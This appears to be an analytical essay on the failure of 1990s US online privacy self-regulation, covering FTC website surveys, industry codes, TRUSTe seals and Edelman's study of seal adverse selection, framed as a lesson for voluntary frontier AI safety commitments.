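# What the Failure of 1990s Online Privacy Self-Regulation Predicts for Frontier AI Governance

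## How was online privacy left to companies?

Between 1995 and 2001 the United States left online privacy largely to self-regulation, meaning that companies wrote, adopted and policed their own rules with no legal duty to do so. Most of the organisations that industry set up to do this had disappeared by 2011. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now make safety promises in much the same way, including the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence that six of them signed on 29 September 2026. The question is how much the privacy record predicts about these promises.

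### What websites collected

In the mid-1990s, owners of commercial websites collected information about visitors partly by asking for it. Registration pages, order forms, surveys and prize contests had boxes for names and addresses, and some requested much more. *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998), a report to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, describes a medical clinic whose doctor-referral page asked visitors for their insurance company and medical problems. The site did not explain what the clinic would do with the answers. A children's site asked whether the child had received stocks or savings bonds as gifts, and who had given them.

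Visitors disclosed the rest of their information without noticing. Each page they opened left a marker, and a site owner could combine the markers into a "clickstream", a trail of where someone had been. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Public Workshop on Consumer Privacy on the Global Information Infrastructure* (1996), a staff report on a two-day meeting that June, the owner could also see the visitor's browser, the type of computer and the address of the page that had led there. Some of this is unavoidable, since a server needs an address to send the page to. Some people at the workshop thought companies could already build a profile of an individual from the trail, while others replied that the files were too large and complex for that.

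Cookies made the trail more useful by letting a server recognize a returning visitor. Before them, a server that had sent out ten pages could not tell whether one visitor had read all ten or ten visitors had read one each. A cookie is a small text file that a site's server places on the visitor's computer and that only that server can read. On the first visit, the server writes a unique identifier into the file, but not the visitor's name. On later visits, it reads the identifier and looks up what it has stored under it, such as which documents the person opened. A newspaper could use this to remember that a reader wanted the Spanish edition, and a shop could use it to keep track of an order. The privacy problem arises when a company links the identifier to a name that someone typed into a form, because the trail is then no longer anonymous. Users did not at first know that the files were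 on their hard drives. Netscape added a cookie alert to version 3.0 of its browser, but users had to switch it on.

Online advertising revenue grew from $906.5 million in 1996 to $1.92 billion in 1998, according to *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), the FTC's next report to Congress. The report also described a new industry that sold software for analysing website visitors and aiming advertisements at them.

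### Principles without a general law

Officials had worked out principles for handling personal records well before the web. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed a code of "fair information practice" for all automated systems that hold personal data. The committee wanted the code in law, with civil and criminal penalties and a right for individuals to sue. Congress built the Privacy Act of 1974 on its principles, but that act covers the federal government's own files and not those of business. Later codes from Canada, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reworked the same ideas, and from all of these the FTC's staff distilled five principles in 1998:

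- Notice: a company tells people what it collects, what it will do with the data and who else may receive them, and it does so before collecting anything.
- Choice: people decide about secondary uses, meaning uses beyond what the transaction needs. Under opt-in the company must wait for a yes; under opt-out it may go ahead until someone objects.
- Access: people can see the data a company holds about them and contest errors.
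- Security: the company keeps the data accurate and guards against loss and misuse.
- Enforcement: somebody checks compliance, and people who suffer a breach have a remedy. Without this, the staff wrote, a code is "merely suggestive rather than prescriptive".

The list leaves out a principle common in the older codes, that a company should collect only the information it needs for a legitimate business purpose. Landesberg and colleagues mentioned it in an endnote but chose not to discuss it. The remaining principles were mostly procedural. A company could satisfy nearly all of them and still gather whatever it liked, provided it told people and gave them a box to tick.

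No general statute put even the short list into force either. Congress had legislated for one kind of record at a time, and by 1996 separate federal laws covered credit reports, bank records, student files, tax returns, cable subscriptions, e-mail, video rentals and phone customers' data. Under a 1988 act, a video shop that disclosed a customer's rentals faced damages of at least $2,500, but no equivalent act covered a website's log of what the same customer had read.

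For most websites that left Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. If a company publishes a promise about personal data and breaks it, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception and seek an injunction or redress. This deception authority has an obvious hole. As a general matter, Landesberg and colleagues conceded, the FTC could not require a firm to have a privacy policy in the first place, and banks, insurers and common carriers lay wholly or partly outside its reach. So a company that promised nothing had little to fear, while one that posted a careful policy took on a legal risk it had not had before. (The word "unfair" gave the FTC a second handle, and in July 1997 its staff warned that selling children's details without involving parents would probably qualify. But the commissioners doubted that this let them demand parental consent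 from every site.)

In 1998 the FTC brought its first internet privacy case, charging GeoCities, one of the most popular sites on the web, with misrepresenting why it collected personal details from adults and children. GeoCities settled, and agreed to post a prominent privacy notice and to get parents' consent before collecting information from children. The FTC could use settlements to obtain protections it could not require by rule, but only from one company at a time and only after that company had made a false statement.

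### Why Washington wanted companies to lead

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took up online privacy at a public workshop in April 1995. Participants said the problem was pressing and the FTC should give self-regulation a chance before considering rules. The FTC held hearings in November 1995 and more workshops in June 1996 and June 1997. It followed the participants' advice on adults' data until 2000, when it concluded in a report that legislation was necessary.

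Industry representatives at the 1996 workshop argued that rules would slow down a medium still taking shape, and that any rule tied to a particular technology would soon be obsolete. They also said that limits on the use of information might breach the First Amendment, and that marketers might leave the internet. Customers who cared about privacy would make their preferences known, they argued, and companies would compete to meet them. The case depended mostly on this last argument, which holds only if customers can tell a careful company from a careless one. Participants at the same workshop said that few sites had privacy policies and that consumers generally knew little about what companies could do with their data.

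Privacy advocates argued that voluntary codes could work, but only where people also had legal rights they could enforce. When engineers demonstrated software that might one day match a user's privacy preferences to a site's practices, the advocates replied that it did nothing about firms that traded in data on people they had never dealt with. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, later complained in its comments for the 1997 workshop that the staff report had not adequately reflected its points, and submitted them again.

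In *Internet Privacy* (1998), the Federal Trade Commission's testimony to a House subcommittee, FTC official David Medine described self-regulation as generally quicker, more flexible and better informed than government rules, because industry knew its own business and regulators would struggle to draw bright lines. The agency also believed that privacy protection would make people more willing to shop online. Its limited powers may have mattered as much, since it could not order websites to adopt privacy policies and had little to work with except encouragement.

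On 1 July 1997 President Clinton and Vice President Gore published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the administration's policy for business on the internet. Reagle (1997) reprinted the text, with notes for the web's standards body, in *W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"*. Under its first principle, "The private sector should lead", Clinton and Gore urged governments to encourage self-regulation wherever appropriate. They also argued that regulation was likely to be out of date by the time it became law. In a memorandum printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), Clinton directed the heads of federal departments to follow the same principles. Numerous businesses and trade associations had contributed to the policy, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a newsletter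 from the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding. It also reported that Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser in charge, had called the Framework a commitment by government not to act.

Clinton and Gore preferred to leave online privacy protection to private efforts, but wrote that if those efforts were not effective, "we will reevaluate this policy". They set no date for the reevaluation and did not say how they would measure effectiveness.

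Some of the urgency came from Europe. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, due to take effect in October 1998, prohibited the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection. The United States had no general privacy law, and instead of proposing one, the administration tried to persuade the Europeans that the American approach was adequate. European officials accepted that an industry code might count, but only to the extent that companies complied with it, and they tied compliance to sanctions and outside verification. Harry Hammitt, in Government Technology's *To Regulate or Not to Regulate* (1998), called the October date a major reason for getting protections in order. American companies therefore had a commercial motive to make self-regulation look credible abroad.

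### What the companies did

At first, trade associations cooperated by sitting on the workshop panels and promising to write guidelines and encourage their members to post their data practices, while companies demonstrated privacy software. When the FTC asked for the guidelines in March 1998, it received nine sets. All encouraged some notice and most encouraged some choice, which for adults always meant opt-out. Most didn't cover access or security, and only one made continued membership depend on compliance. The five principles had been reduced to what people came to call notice and choice, under which a company states its data practices and lets users opt out of some of them.

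One industry group had stronger written rules. In December 1997, fourteen companies that sold information for identifying and locating people agreed to annual reviews by an outside firm, with public results. Those that supplied data also agreed not to sell to anyone whose practices broke the group's principles. The FTC called this a promising model. According to *Many Failures* (2011), a critical history by the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, the industry group shut down in 2001.

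Industry also funded the two surveys on which the FTC based its 1999 assessment. Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, conducted these surveys of website privacy notices in March 1999, one of them commissioned by the industry's coalition. FTC staff did not have access to the underlying data.

The Online Privacy Alliance, an industry coalition, formed early in 1998. By July it had thirty-nine corporations and twelve associations, and a year later it had more than eighty members. America Online, Microsoft and the Direct Marketing Association all belonged, and Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, advised it. The Alliance published its guidelines on 22 June 1998, the same month the FTC told Congress that effective self-regulation had not yet taken hold. Members agreed to post a privacy policy that covered what data they collected, how they used it, who else might receive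 it, what choices users had, and how they handled security and access.

The Online Privacy Alliance's guidelines offered more than the earlier codes, since they touched all the FTC's principles, but they may not have bound companies much. The Alliance's *Privacy Guidelines Commentary* (1998), submitted during the transatlantic talks on data transfers, explains where the drafters compromised. Users could opt out when a company wanted to use their data for an unrelated purpose. For passing data to others, the guidelines said only that companies "should" offer an opt-out, although the vast majority of members considered one mandatory. The drafters chose the softer word to leave room for disclosures under law or contract, and for businesses that provide a service in exchange for personal information and the right to use it, as much of the web later did.

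Access was narrower still, as the drafters intended people only to check and correct information they had supplied online, not to see everything a company held on them. Demographic data that a company obtained from other sources would usually count as proprietary and fall outside the guidelines.

The Alliance relied on others for enforcement. It recommended privacy seals, badges that a website displays after paying a private program such as TRUSTe or BBBOnLine to approve its practices. Landesberg and Mazzarella found that the Alliance neither monitored nor punished its members, and spent most of its effort persuading other businesses to post policies. The Alliance's drafters wrote that a company that claims to follow a privacy policy is legally exposed if it does not, and that self-regulation relies heavily on the enforcement of existing law. The penalty for breaking a policy therefore came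 from the FTC's authority to act against deceptive practices.

### What each side gained

Companies got rules they could fit to their own businesses, which they said would keep pace with technology better than any statute could. They also hoped to earn customers' trust. The FTC could report progress without asking Congress for a general law, and the administration could point to self-regulation when dealing with the Europeans. Privacy advocates gained a hearing but little they could enforce. The FTC's own commissioners disagreed about the value of self-regulation. In statements attached to the 1999 report, Orson Swindle credited public-private cooperation with faster progress than laws would bring, while Sheila Anthony thought progress was far too slow and notice was of little use where the practices behind it were "toothless".

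Critics accuse the companies of forestalling, which means acting voluntarily to make a binding law less likely. The World Privacy Forum described the programs of these years as a "Potemkin Village", put up quickly to keep regulators away and neglected once the regulators lost interest; the Alliance's last substantive activity seems to date from 2001. The timing of the Alliance's formation fits the charge. In July 1997 the FTC told two congressional committee chairmen that it would report in June 1998, and announced that it would judge self-regulation by counting the sites that offered notice and choice. The Alliance formed between those two dates. The timing doesn't prove this motive, and a company may want its customers' trust and dislike regulation at the same time.

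Officials openly warned companies that Congress might pass a binding law if they did nothing. Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House subcommittee on consumer protection, responded to the June 1998 report by telling companies to write voluntary guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you", according to the Associated Press' *Internet privacy rights*. Commerce Secretary William Daley gave a similar warning that month, according to the trade news story *Privacy Alliance Responds to FTC Pressure* (1998).

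FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky warned in July, in the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), that the government would need new powers unless industry could demonstrate broad and effective programs by the end of the year. He presented a model law that would have required every consumer-oriented commercial site to provide notice, choice, access and security. Companies that followed government-approved industry guidelines would have counted as complying. The Alliance's founding members had already pledged to have their own privacy policies in place by about the same date.

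## Did websites do what the industry promised?

The industry had promised that websites would tell visitors what they did with personal data, which anyone could check by visiting the sites. FTC staff checked in March 1998 and again in February and March 2000, and Mary Culnan checked in March 1999 in her two industry-funded surveys. Each time, researchers opened a site, noted whether it asked for personal information, and read whatever the owner had posted about privacy. But each round used a different list of sites and a different standard for the postings, which caused much of the later dispute over the results.

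### Three rounds of counting

In 1998, FTC staff surveyed 1,401 websites in six samples. The main sample of 674 sites represented all US commercial sites likely to interest consumers. In that sample, 92% of sites collected personal information, 14% posted anything about what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Staff sampled health, retail and financial sites separately and found them no better. Among financial sites, 97% collected personal information and 16% posted anything about what they did with it.

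The 111 busiest sites did far better, with 71% posting some disclosure. Children's sites fell in between, with 54% of 212 posting some disclosure. Of those 212 sites, 89% collected personal information from children, but only 23% told children to ask a parent first. According to Landesberg and Mazzarella, just 1% required a parent's consent before collecting or disclosing a child's details. Landesberg and colleagues concluded that industry's efforts had "fallen far short of what is needed to protect consumers".

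For the 1999 round, Culnan drew 361 sites from a ranking of the 7,500 busiest servers on the web. Of these, 93% collected personal information, 66% posted at least one disclosure and 44% posted a privacy policy. Only 36 sites, or 10%, touched on all four principles of notice, choice, access and security. Her other survey, for the Online Privacy Alliance, covered the 100 busiest sites, of which 93 posted at least one disclosure and 22 touched on all four principles. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *The Emperor's New Clothes* (1999), a consumer group's comments on the 361-site survey, treated the extent of data collection as the "most irrefutable finding".

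Some of the rise from 14% to 66% in a single year comes from sampling different lists of sites. The FTC drew its 1998 sample from more than 225,000 commercial sites, most of them presumably small, while Culnan drew hers from the busiest 7,500. Her method also favoured the largest companies, which ran several servers and so had several chances of selection. The busiest sites allow a fairer comparison, and they did improve, with the share making some disclosure rising from 71% to 93%.

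The FTC's second survey, reported to Congress in *Privacy Online* (2000), went deeper than the other two. Staff examined a random sample of 335 sites from a list of about 5,600 US commercial sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month. They separately examined 91 of the 100 busiest sites, leaving out nine that were foreign, inaccessible or otherwise unsuitable. One group recorded what information each site collected and printed every privacy statement. Another looked for third-party cookies, and a third read the printouts and answered a fixed set of questions about them. Nobody in these groups had designed the survey or analysed its results.

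After 1998, neither Culnan nor the FTC went back to small sites, where the first survey had found the least disclosure.

### One sample, many scores

In the 2000 random sample of 335 sites, 88%, or about 295, posted at least one privacy disclosure. Staff counted any remark as a disclosure, even the line "This is a Secure Order Form" on an order page.

The tests of substance applied only to the 324 sites that collected identifying information such as a name or an e-mail address. To pass on notice, a company had to post a privacy policy and say something about what data it collected, how it used the data, and whether it gave the data to others. To pass on choice, it had to let visitors decide whether to receive its messages and whether it could share their details, or state that it neither sent messages nor shared details. About 133 sites, or 41%, passed on both notice and choice. About 65,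 or 20%, also passed on access and security. Only 27 of the 335 sites, or 8%, displayed a privacy seal, and about 14 of them met all four principles.

So one can truthfully report that nearly nine in ten busy sites addressed privacy, or that one in five did. The FTC's staff also worked out what the same answers would have yielded under other scoring rules:

| What a company had to post | Random sample | Busiest sites |
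|---|---|---|
| Any remark about personal data | 88% | 100% |
| Notice, and either kind of choice | 54% | 87% |
| Notice, and both kinds of choice | 41% | 60% |
| All four principles, with either kind of choice | 27% | 63% |
| All four, scored roughly as in 1999 | 25% | 57% |
| All four, as the FTC scored them | 20% | 42% |
| All four, with a stricter test of access | 11% | 27% |
| A privacy seal | 8% | 45% |

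(The first and last rows cover every site in the sample, the rest only those that collected identifying data.)

Among the busiest sites, the share covering all four principles is 27% or 63%, depending on what counts as choice or access. Defenders of self-regulation could cite the rows near the top of the table, and critics the rows near the bottom.

The FTC passed a site only if it met all four principles, so a company with a good policy that omitted security failed. But staff applied a lenient "at least some" rule to each principle. A company earned credit for access if it let people update an e-mail address, whatever else it held on them. One sentence about protecting data counted as security, and a consent box that the company had already ticked counted as choice. The stricter test of access in the table required companies to let people both see some of their data and correct or delete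 it, which was closer to what the FTC thought fair practice required. Because the scoring was lenient, even 11% is a generous estimate of how many sites in the random sample offered the full set of protections.

Weighting sites by traffic raises the share with privacy seals from 8% to 36%, because busier sites were much more likely to have one. The weighted figure is closer to what a typical visitor saw, but it obscures the FTC's concern that good practice had not spread beyond the leading sites.

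The share of sites that covered all four principles in the 1999 survey depends heavily on which sites are counted. Thirty-six of Culnan's 361 sites touched on all four, which gives the 10% in the FTC's report. Thirty-two of them also posted contact information. Those 32 were 8.9% of all sites, 9.5% of the sites that collected personal information, and 13.6% of the sites that both collected it and posted some disclosure. In comments on a draft of the results, the FTC had put the share of data-collecting sites that covered all four at 12%. Culnan's later journal article, *Protecting Privacy Online*, gives the figure as 14% of disclosures.

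The last of these measures is narrower than the others because it covers only the quality of existing disclosures and leaves out every company that posted nothing. If half of those companies had posted a line about secure ordering, the score would have fallen, although visitors would have been no worse off. Among the 100 busiest sites, the choice of measure hardly mattered, and the figure stayed between 22% and 24%, because nearly all of them collected data and posted something.

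### What nobody tested

All of these numbers measure what companies wrote, and in 1998, 1999 and 2000 nobody checked whether a company that promised not to sell addresses was selling them. The FTC acknowledged this in its 2000 report, and added that its results gave a picture "both simpler and clearer than the underlying reality".

A company might protect its customers' data well without saying so, or promise protection it didn't provide. An FTC advisory committee on access and security, made up of forty experts, business representatives and advocates, concluded that nobody could judge a site's security by looking for notices. In 1999 the FTC announced a settlement with Liberty Financial, whose website for young investors had asked children about their families' finances. The company had told the children that their answers would be anonymous, but according to the FTC it kept the answers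 in identifiable form. A surveyor who visited the site would have recorded that promise as a privacy disclosure.

TRUSTe, one of the seal programs, checked companies' conduct by planting traceable records in their databases to see whether they honoured requests for removal. Doing this for 335 companies would have taken far more time than reading their web pages, and might have required the companies' cooperation.

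Many of the policies were poor even as written, and the staff who read them reported frustration with their contradictory language. One company wrote that it did not sell or rent user information to anyone, but elsewhere in the same policy it listed many circumstances in which business partners and sponsors might receive it. Another invited customers who wanted its e-mails to get in touch, which sounds like opt-in, but in the next sentence it told those who did not want them to write and say so, and said it would do its best to comply. Many companies also reserved the right to change their policy at any time and told visitors to check back.

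The count of third-party cookies is the survey's closest thing to a test of behaviour, because staff recorded what each site did as well as what its owner had posted. At 57% of sites in the random sample, an outside company tried to place a cookie on the visitor's computer. Most of these cookies belonged to advertising networks that built profiles of people across many sites. Only 22% of the sites with third-party cookies disclosed that outside companies might place them. A site could pass the survey's test for notice without this disclosure, so some of the sites that scored well probably did not provide it. This is the survey's most damaging result, because visitors had almost no way of noticing the practice themselves.

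### From more time to a law

In June 1998 all five commissioners voted to release the first report. They asked Congress for a law to protect children and postponed the question of adults. The following month, along with Pitofsky's warning about the end of the year, they recommended that Congress hold off on a general law.

In the 3–1 vote of July 1999, Pitofsky, Mozelle Thompson and Swindle agreed that legislation was "not appropriate at this time", while Anthony wanted minimum standards in law. She objected to the gap between the 93% to 99% of sites that collected personal information and the roughly 10% to 20% that covered all four principles. But Pitofsky, according to the FTC's announcement, said that this was "not the occasion to declare victory", and Thompson warned Congress not to rule out legislation if swift progress did not follow.

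By May 2000 Thompson and Pitofsky had changed sides. With Anthony they formed a 3–2 majority that asked Congress for a law much like the model Pitofsky had presented in 1998, but without its allowance for companies that followed approved industry guidelines. An agency would write the detailed rules, and self-regulation would continue alongside the law. Congress did not pass such a law. The majority praised the industry's leaders but concluded that voluntary efforts could not ensure that the rest of the market would follow their example. Fewer than half of the sites in the random sample met even the notice and choice standards, and the majority considered enforcement to be missing because only 8% of sites had seals. They also cited polls on consumers' worries and forecasts of lost sales.

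It is odd that the commissioners treated 10% in 1999 as a reason to wait and 20% in 2000 as a reason to legislate. Their 1999 report set no target, so no result could clearly pass or fail. The majority had probably run out of patience, since the 2000 survey was the third and five years had passed since the first workshop. That was a reasonable basis for the decision, but a different one from the survey results.

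### The case against the majority

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, Swindle called the 2000 report "embarrassingly flawed", and he was largely right about the measurement. The majority compared its 20% with Culnan's 10% as if they were similar, but Culnan had given credit for any one element of a principle, while the FTC now required several elements of notice and both kinds of choice. Under the closest equivalent scoring, the random sample had risen from 10% to 25% in a year, and the busiest sites from 22% to 57%. The FTC put those figures in its endnotes. Swindle was less careful with numbers that supported his case. He described the rise in disclosures from 14% to 66% to 88% as directly comparable, even though the lists changed after 1998.

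He also objected to the majority's standard. If self-regulation fails whenever it cannot ensure that the whole market follows the leaders, he argued, it will always fail, because no voluntary scheme has ever brought in every firm. This is a strong objection to the majority's wording but a weaker one to their evidence, because 59% of busy sites did not provide both notice and choice, which is far more than a few stragglers.

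He also found the treatment of seals misleading. Nearly half of the busiest sites had one, companies without one might still improve to compete, and the FTC could already act against anyone who broke a published promise. The majority had also given little credit to efforts like the Direct Marketing Association's privacy program, which more than 2,000 companies had signed up to and which the association required its members to follow.

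Swindle's best argument concerned costs, which the majority had not estimated. The children's privacy rules had taken effect a month earlier, and newspapers were already reporting that some small companies had stopped serving children. One lawyer put the cost for her clients at $60,000 to $100,000 a year. This evidence was thin, but the majority had none to counter it. Giving customers access to their files carried a particular risk, because a company that shows a file to the wrong person causes the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A lawyer on the advisory committee reported estimates that under 1% of customers used access when companies offered it. Swindle also asked who would pay for services that companies had funded by selling data, and whether restrictions on such sales would survive a First Amendment challenge. He complained that the staff's recommendation had leaked to the press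 on 11 May, four days before the committee delivered its final report.

Swindle's most effective argument was about lost sales. The majority cited a forecast that privacy fears might cost online shops up to $18 billion by 2002. Swindle's office read the full study and found that the forecast assumed the industry would do nothing and the government would pass a law that confirmed consumers' fears. The majority was therefore supporting its call for legislation with a forecast that counted legislation among the causes of the loss. It also cited a poll that asked people whether they had ever decided against a purchase because of privacy, which would have counted someone who then bought the same thing from another site.

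In *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, Leary, who had joined the FTC after the 1999 report, agreed with the majority that some law was appropriate. Four of the five commissioners therefore favored some kind of legislation, despite the 3–2 vote. Leary objected that the survey measured "inputs" (policies) and not "outputs" (the effect of those policies on what consumers believed and did). The same figures might mean that shoppers were rewarding the sites with better policies, or that they cared less about privacy than they told pollsters.

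Leary wanted the law to require clear and standardised notice, and in most cases nothing more. He thought that an increase in the number of privacy policies might even do harm, because visitors could take the mere mention of privacy for protection. He favoured legislation because personal information cannot be taken back once it has spread, and the damage may last for years, whereas someone who regrets an ordinary purchase usually loses no more than the price. His model was the FTC's guidance on environmental advertising, which governed the use of words like "recyclable" without requiring any product to be recyclable, and manufacturers had still improved their products.

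Leary also thought it illogical to regulate only the web. The majority's proposal would have required Amazon to offer access and choice, but not a local bookshop that kept the same customer records. He pointed out that the FTC's own online privacy policy offered only notice.

Both dissenters trusted informed customers to discipline companies, and Swindle agreed that if a law was unavoidable, it should require only notice. But customers can punish only the practices they know about, and most owners of sites with third-party cookies had not disclosed them. A notice law might have fixed that, at least if people read the notices, but it would not have shown whether the notices were true. Someone had to check what companies actually did, and the industry had given that job to the seal programs.

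## Why did seals and paid assessors miss bad conduct?

TRUSTe, the first and largest seal program, opened on 10 June 1997. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and CommerceNet, an industry consortium, had founded it as a non-profit. BBBOnLine, a subsidiary of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, launched its privacy seal in March 1999. Both programs promised to check whether companies followed their privacy policies, which the FTC's surveyors had not tried to do.

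TRUSTe's founders first planned three icons to show whether a site's privacy policy was good, acceptable or bad. According to Slashdot's *TRUSTe Decides Its Own Fate Today*, a hostile column by Jamie McCarthy, no company wanted to display the bad one, so TRUSTe settled on a single badge. The badge meant that a company had a privacy policy and, as far as TRUSTe knew, had not broken it.

### How a company got a seal and kept it

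A company that wanted the seal downloaded a licence agreement and an invoice from TRUSTe's website, then returned the signed agreement with its fee, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Becomes TRUSTe Sponsor and Licensee*. By 2007 TRUSTe also asked applicants to complete a self-assessment of their practices. A TRUSTe employee checked the site against the program's requirements before awarding the seal and rechecked it periodically for changes. TRUSTe planted traceable records in licensees' databases, and if it suspected a breach, it could send in an outside auditing firm.

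Since December 1998 TRUSTe's rules, modeled on guidelines drafted by a coalition of companies called the Online Privacy Alliance, had required notice, choice, access and security. Landesberg and Mazzarella noted that some licensees were still on older terms the following summer. The companies that displayed the seal paid for it, and only TRUSTe could take it away.

TRUSTe depended heavily on the public to find violations. Under its *Watchdog Compliance and Escalation Process* (2000), complainants first had to try to settle the matter with the company and then fill in an online form, since TRUSTe returned complaints that came by phone or post. They had to allege that the company had used their own information, or their child's, in a way that its published policy did not allow. TRUSTe would not consider a complaint that only sought money or only alleged a breach of the law. TRUSTe alone decided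 which complaints were eligible, and it gave the company five business days to answer. If the complainant did not respond to that answer within ten business days, TRUSTe closed the case.

A complainant who won could get the company to correct the data or change its policy or practices, and TRUSTe could order an outside audit, but it could not award compensation. A company that refused to comply would lose its seal, and TRUSTe would refer the case to a government agency such as the FTC. Both sides had to agree not to subpoena TRUSTe's staff or records in any later lawsuit.

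Complaints had the same weakness as market pressure, since people can act only on what they notice. Someone who gets junk mail usually doesn't know which of fifty websites sold the address.

### Conduct outside the seal's scope

TRUSTe's first embarrassment was GeoCities, which applied for a seal in April 1998 and received it in May, while the FTC was investigating the company. When the FTC announced its settlement in August, TRUSTe replied that the alleged violations had begun before GeoCities joined. TRUSTe would not say whether the allegations were true.

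In March 1999 it emerged that Microsoft's software had been putting an identifying number into users' documents, which the company could match to the people who had registered the software. TRUSTe ruled that this did not involve Microsoft's website, and that the website had complied with all of TRUSTe's principles. McCarthy objected that Microsoft's privacy page, which displayed the seal, also covered online software registration, which was how Microsoft got the names.

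Slashdot's *TRUSTe and RealNetworks Wrap-Up* reports that TRUSTe asked Microsoft for an audit and Microsoft refused. The licence covered only privacy violations that took place over the web, so TRUSTe had no right to insist. But another clause let TRUSTe end the agreement for any reason, so it could have withdrawn the seal and chose not to. Microsoft also sponsored TRUSTe at $100,000 a year.

In November 1999 TRUSTe gave the same answer about RealNetworks, whose music player, RealJukebox, had been collecting users' personal data without their knowledge. The seal did not apply because the player was software, not a website. Salon's *Honesty is the best policy* (1999) quotes TRUSTe's communications director, Dave Steer, as saying that RealNetworks "didn't breach the contract". He said a site would lose the seal only if it violated its policy repeatedly, and that TRUSTe had never revoked one.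 He denied that fees affected how TRUSTe treated its members.

Steer was probably right about the contract, but few visitors would have guessed that a privacy seal on a software company's website did not cover its software. TRUSTe admitted as much when it announced that it would extend its program to software. According to the FTC's 2015 complaint against TRUSTe, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, the software seal began in 2006.

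Deja News, a site for reading online discussions, could not use the same excuse. In April 1999 an outsider discovered that when a reader clicked an e-mail address to write to someone, the site recorded that address and the reader's IP address. TRUSTe asked the company to add clarifying language to its privacy statement. Deja News went further and decided on its own to stop recording these IP addresses. TRUSTe asked only for new wording because it checked companies against their own policies, and a certifier that does this can resolve almost any mismatch by having the company rewrite the policy.

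TRUSTe did get an audit later that year, after a security hole in Microsoft's Hotmail service left all users' e-mail open for a few hours. Microsoft agreed to hire an outside firm to review the incident and repairs, and TRUSTe's executive director, Bob Lewin, said in a statement published by Microsoft that the report showed "the self-governance process works". McCarthy thought the review was little more than Microsoft would have done anyway. In October 1999, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had helped create TRUSTe, told the FTC that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation.

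### Did the seal attract the wrong companies?

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School tested whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one. He took about half a million of the web's most popular sites from the records of a large American internet provider. He judged their conduct using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its systems gave each web form its own e-mail address and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each program they found on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. He then compared SiteAdvisor's verdicts with the membership lists that TRUSTe and BBBOnLine published.

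| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Based on these figures alone, a visitor should have put the chance that a site was untrustworthy at about 1 in 40 before seeing the seal and about 1 in 18 after.

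Edelman explained this by adverse selection, which happens when one side of a deal knows something the other cannot see, and the terms attract the wrong people. A seal that is easy to get attracts the wrong companies because a well-known shop gains only a little from it, while a site that plans to abuse its visitors' addresses gains a lot. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, against 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

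One might expect visitors to stop believing in such a seal, and companies to stop paying for it. Edelman suggested that some visitors learn slowly. TRUSTe's first licensees were respectable companies, and their reputation rubbed off on the companies that joined later. When he looked up old membership lists, he found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 members of January 1998, 1.8% among the 1,467 of January 2000, and 3.4% among the 1,554 of January 2006. (He had no record of how sites had behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.)

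One weakness of the result is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe set no limit on how much e-mail a company could send and, for its website seal, had no rules about software downloads. A company could bombard its customers with messages, say so in its policy, and deserve both the seal and SiteAdvisor's bad mark. Edelman replied that users care about the outcome and take a seal as a sign of good business practice. That seems right to me about what visitors wanted, but it makes the study a test of what the seal meant to the public, not of how diligently TRUSTe applied its own rules. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

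More complex sites can also fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimated effect of TRUSTe's seal fell by about a third but remained statistically significant.

TRUSTe (2006) answered an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor tended to err on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that, of four bad licensees Edelman had named, two had left the program, one remained, and the fourth had never held a seal and was listed because of a database error. That error lowers confidence in TRUSTe's own records, but it also counts against Edelman's data. In the comments, Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe, added that some companies had left the program because Edelman had pointed them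 out. She wrote that "Ben's job is to weed out the bad guys", while TRUSTe's was to make companies change their practices.

Edelman and TRUSTe also disagree about enforcement. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003 in TRUSTe's published reports, and none had led TRUSTe to require a change, order an on-site audit or revoke a seal. TRUSTe said it had terminated Gratis Internet, a company that offered free iPods, after complaints. TRUSTe's *Watchdog Advisories* list a termination notice in February 2005, an agreement to work together two days later, and then a refusal to recertify the company because it had not finished the required changes. The New York Attorney General later accused Gratis of selling the details of 7.2 million users in violation of its own policy. TRUSTe had acted before the state did, but Edelman noted that TRUSTe had cleared Gratis in 2004.

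### The reviews that did not happen

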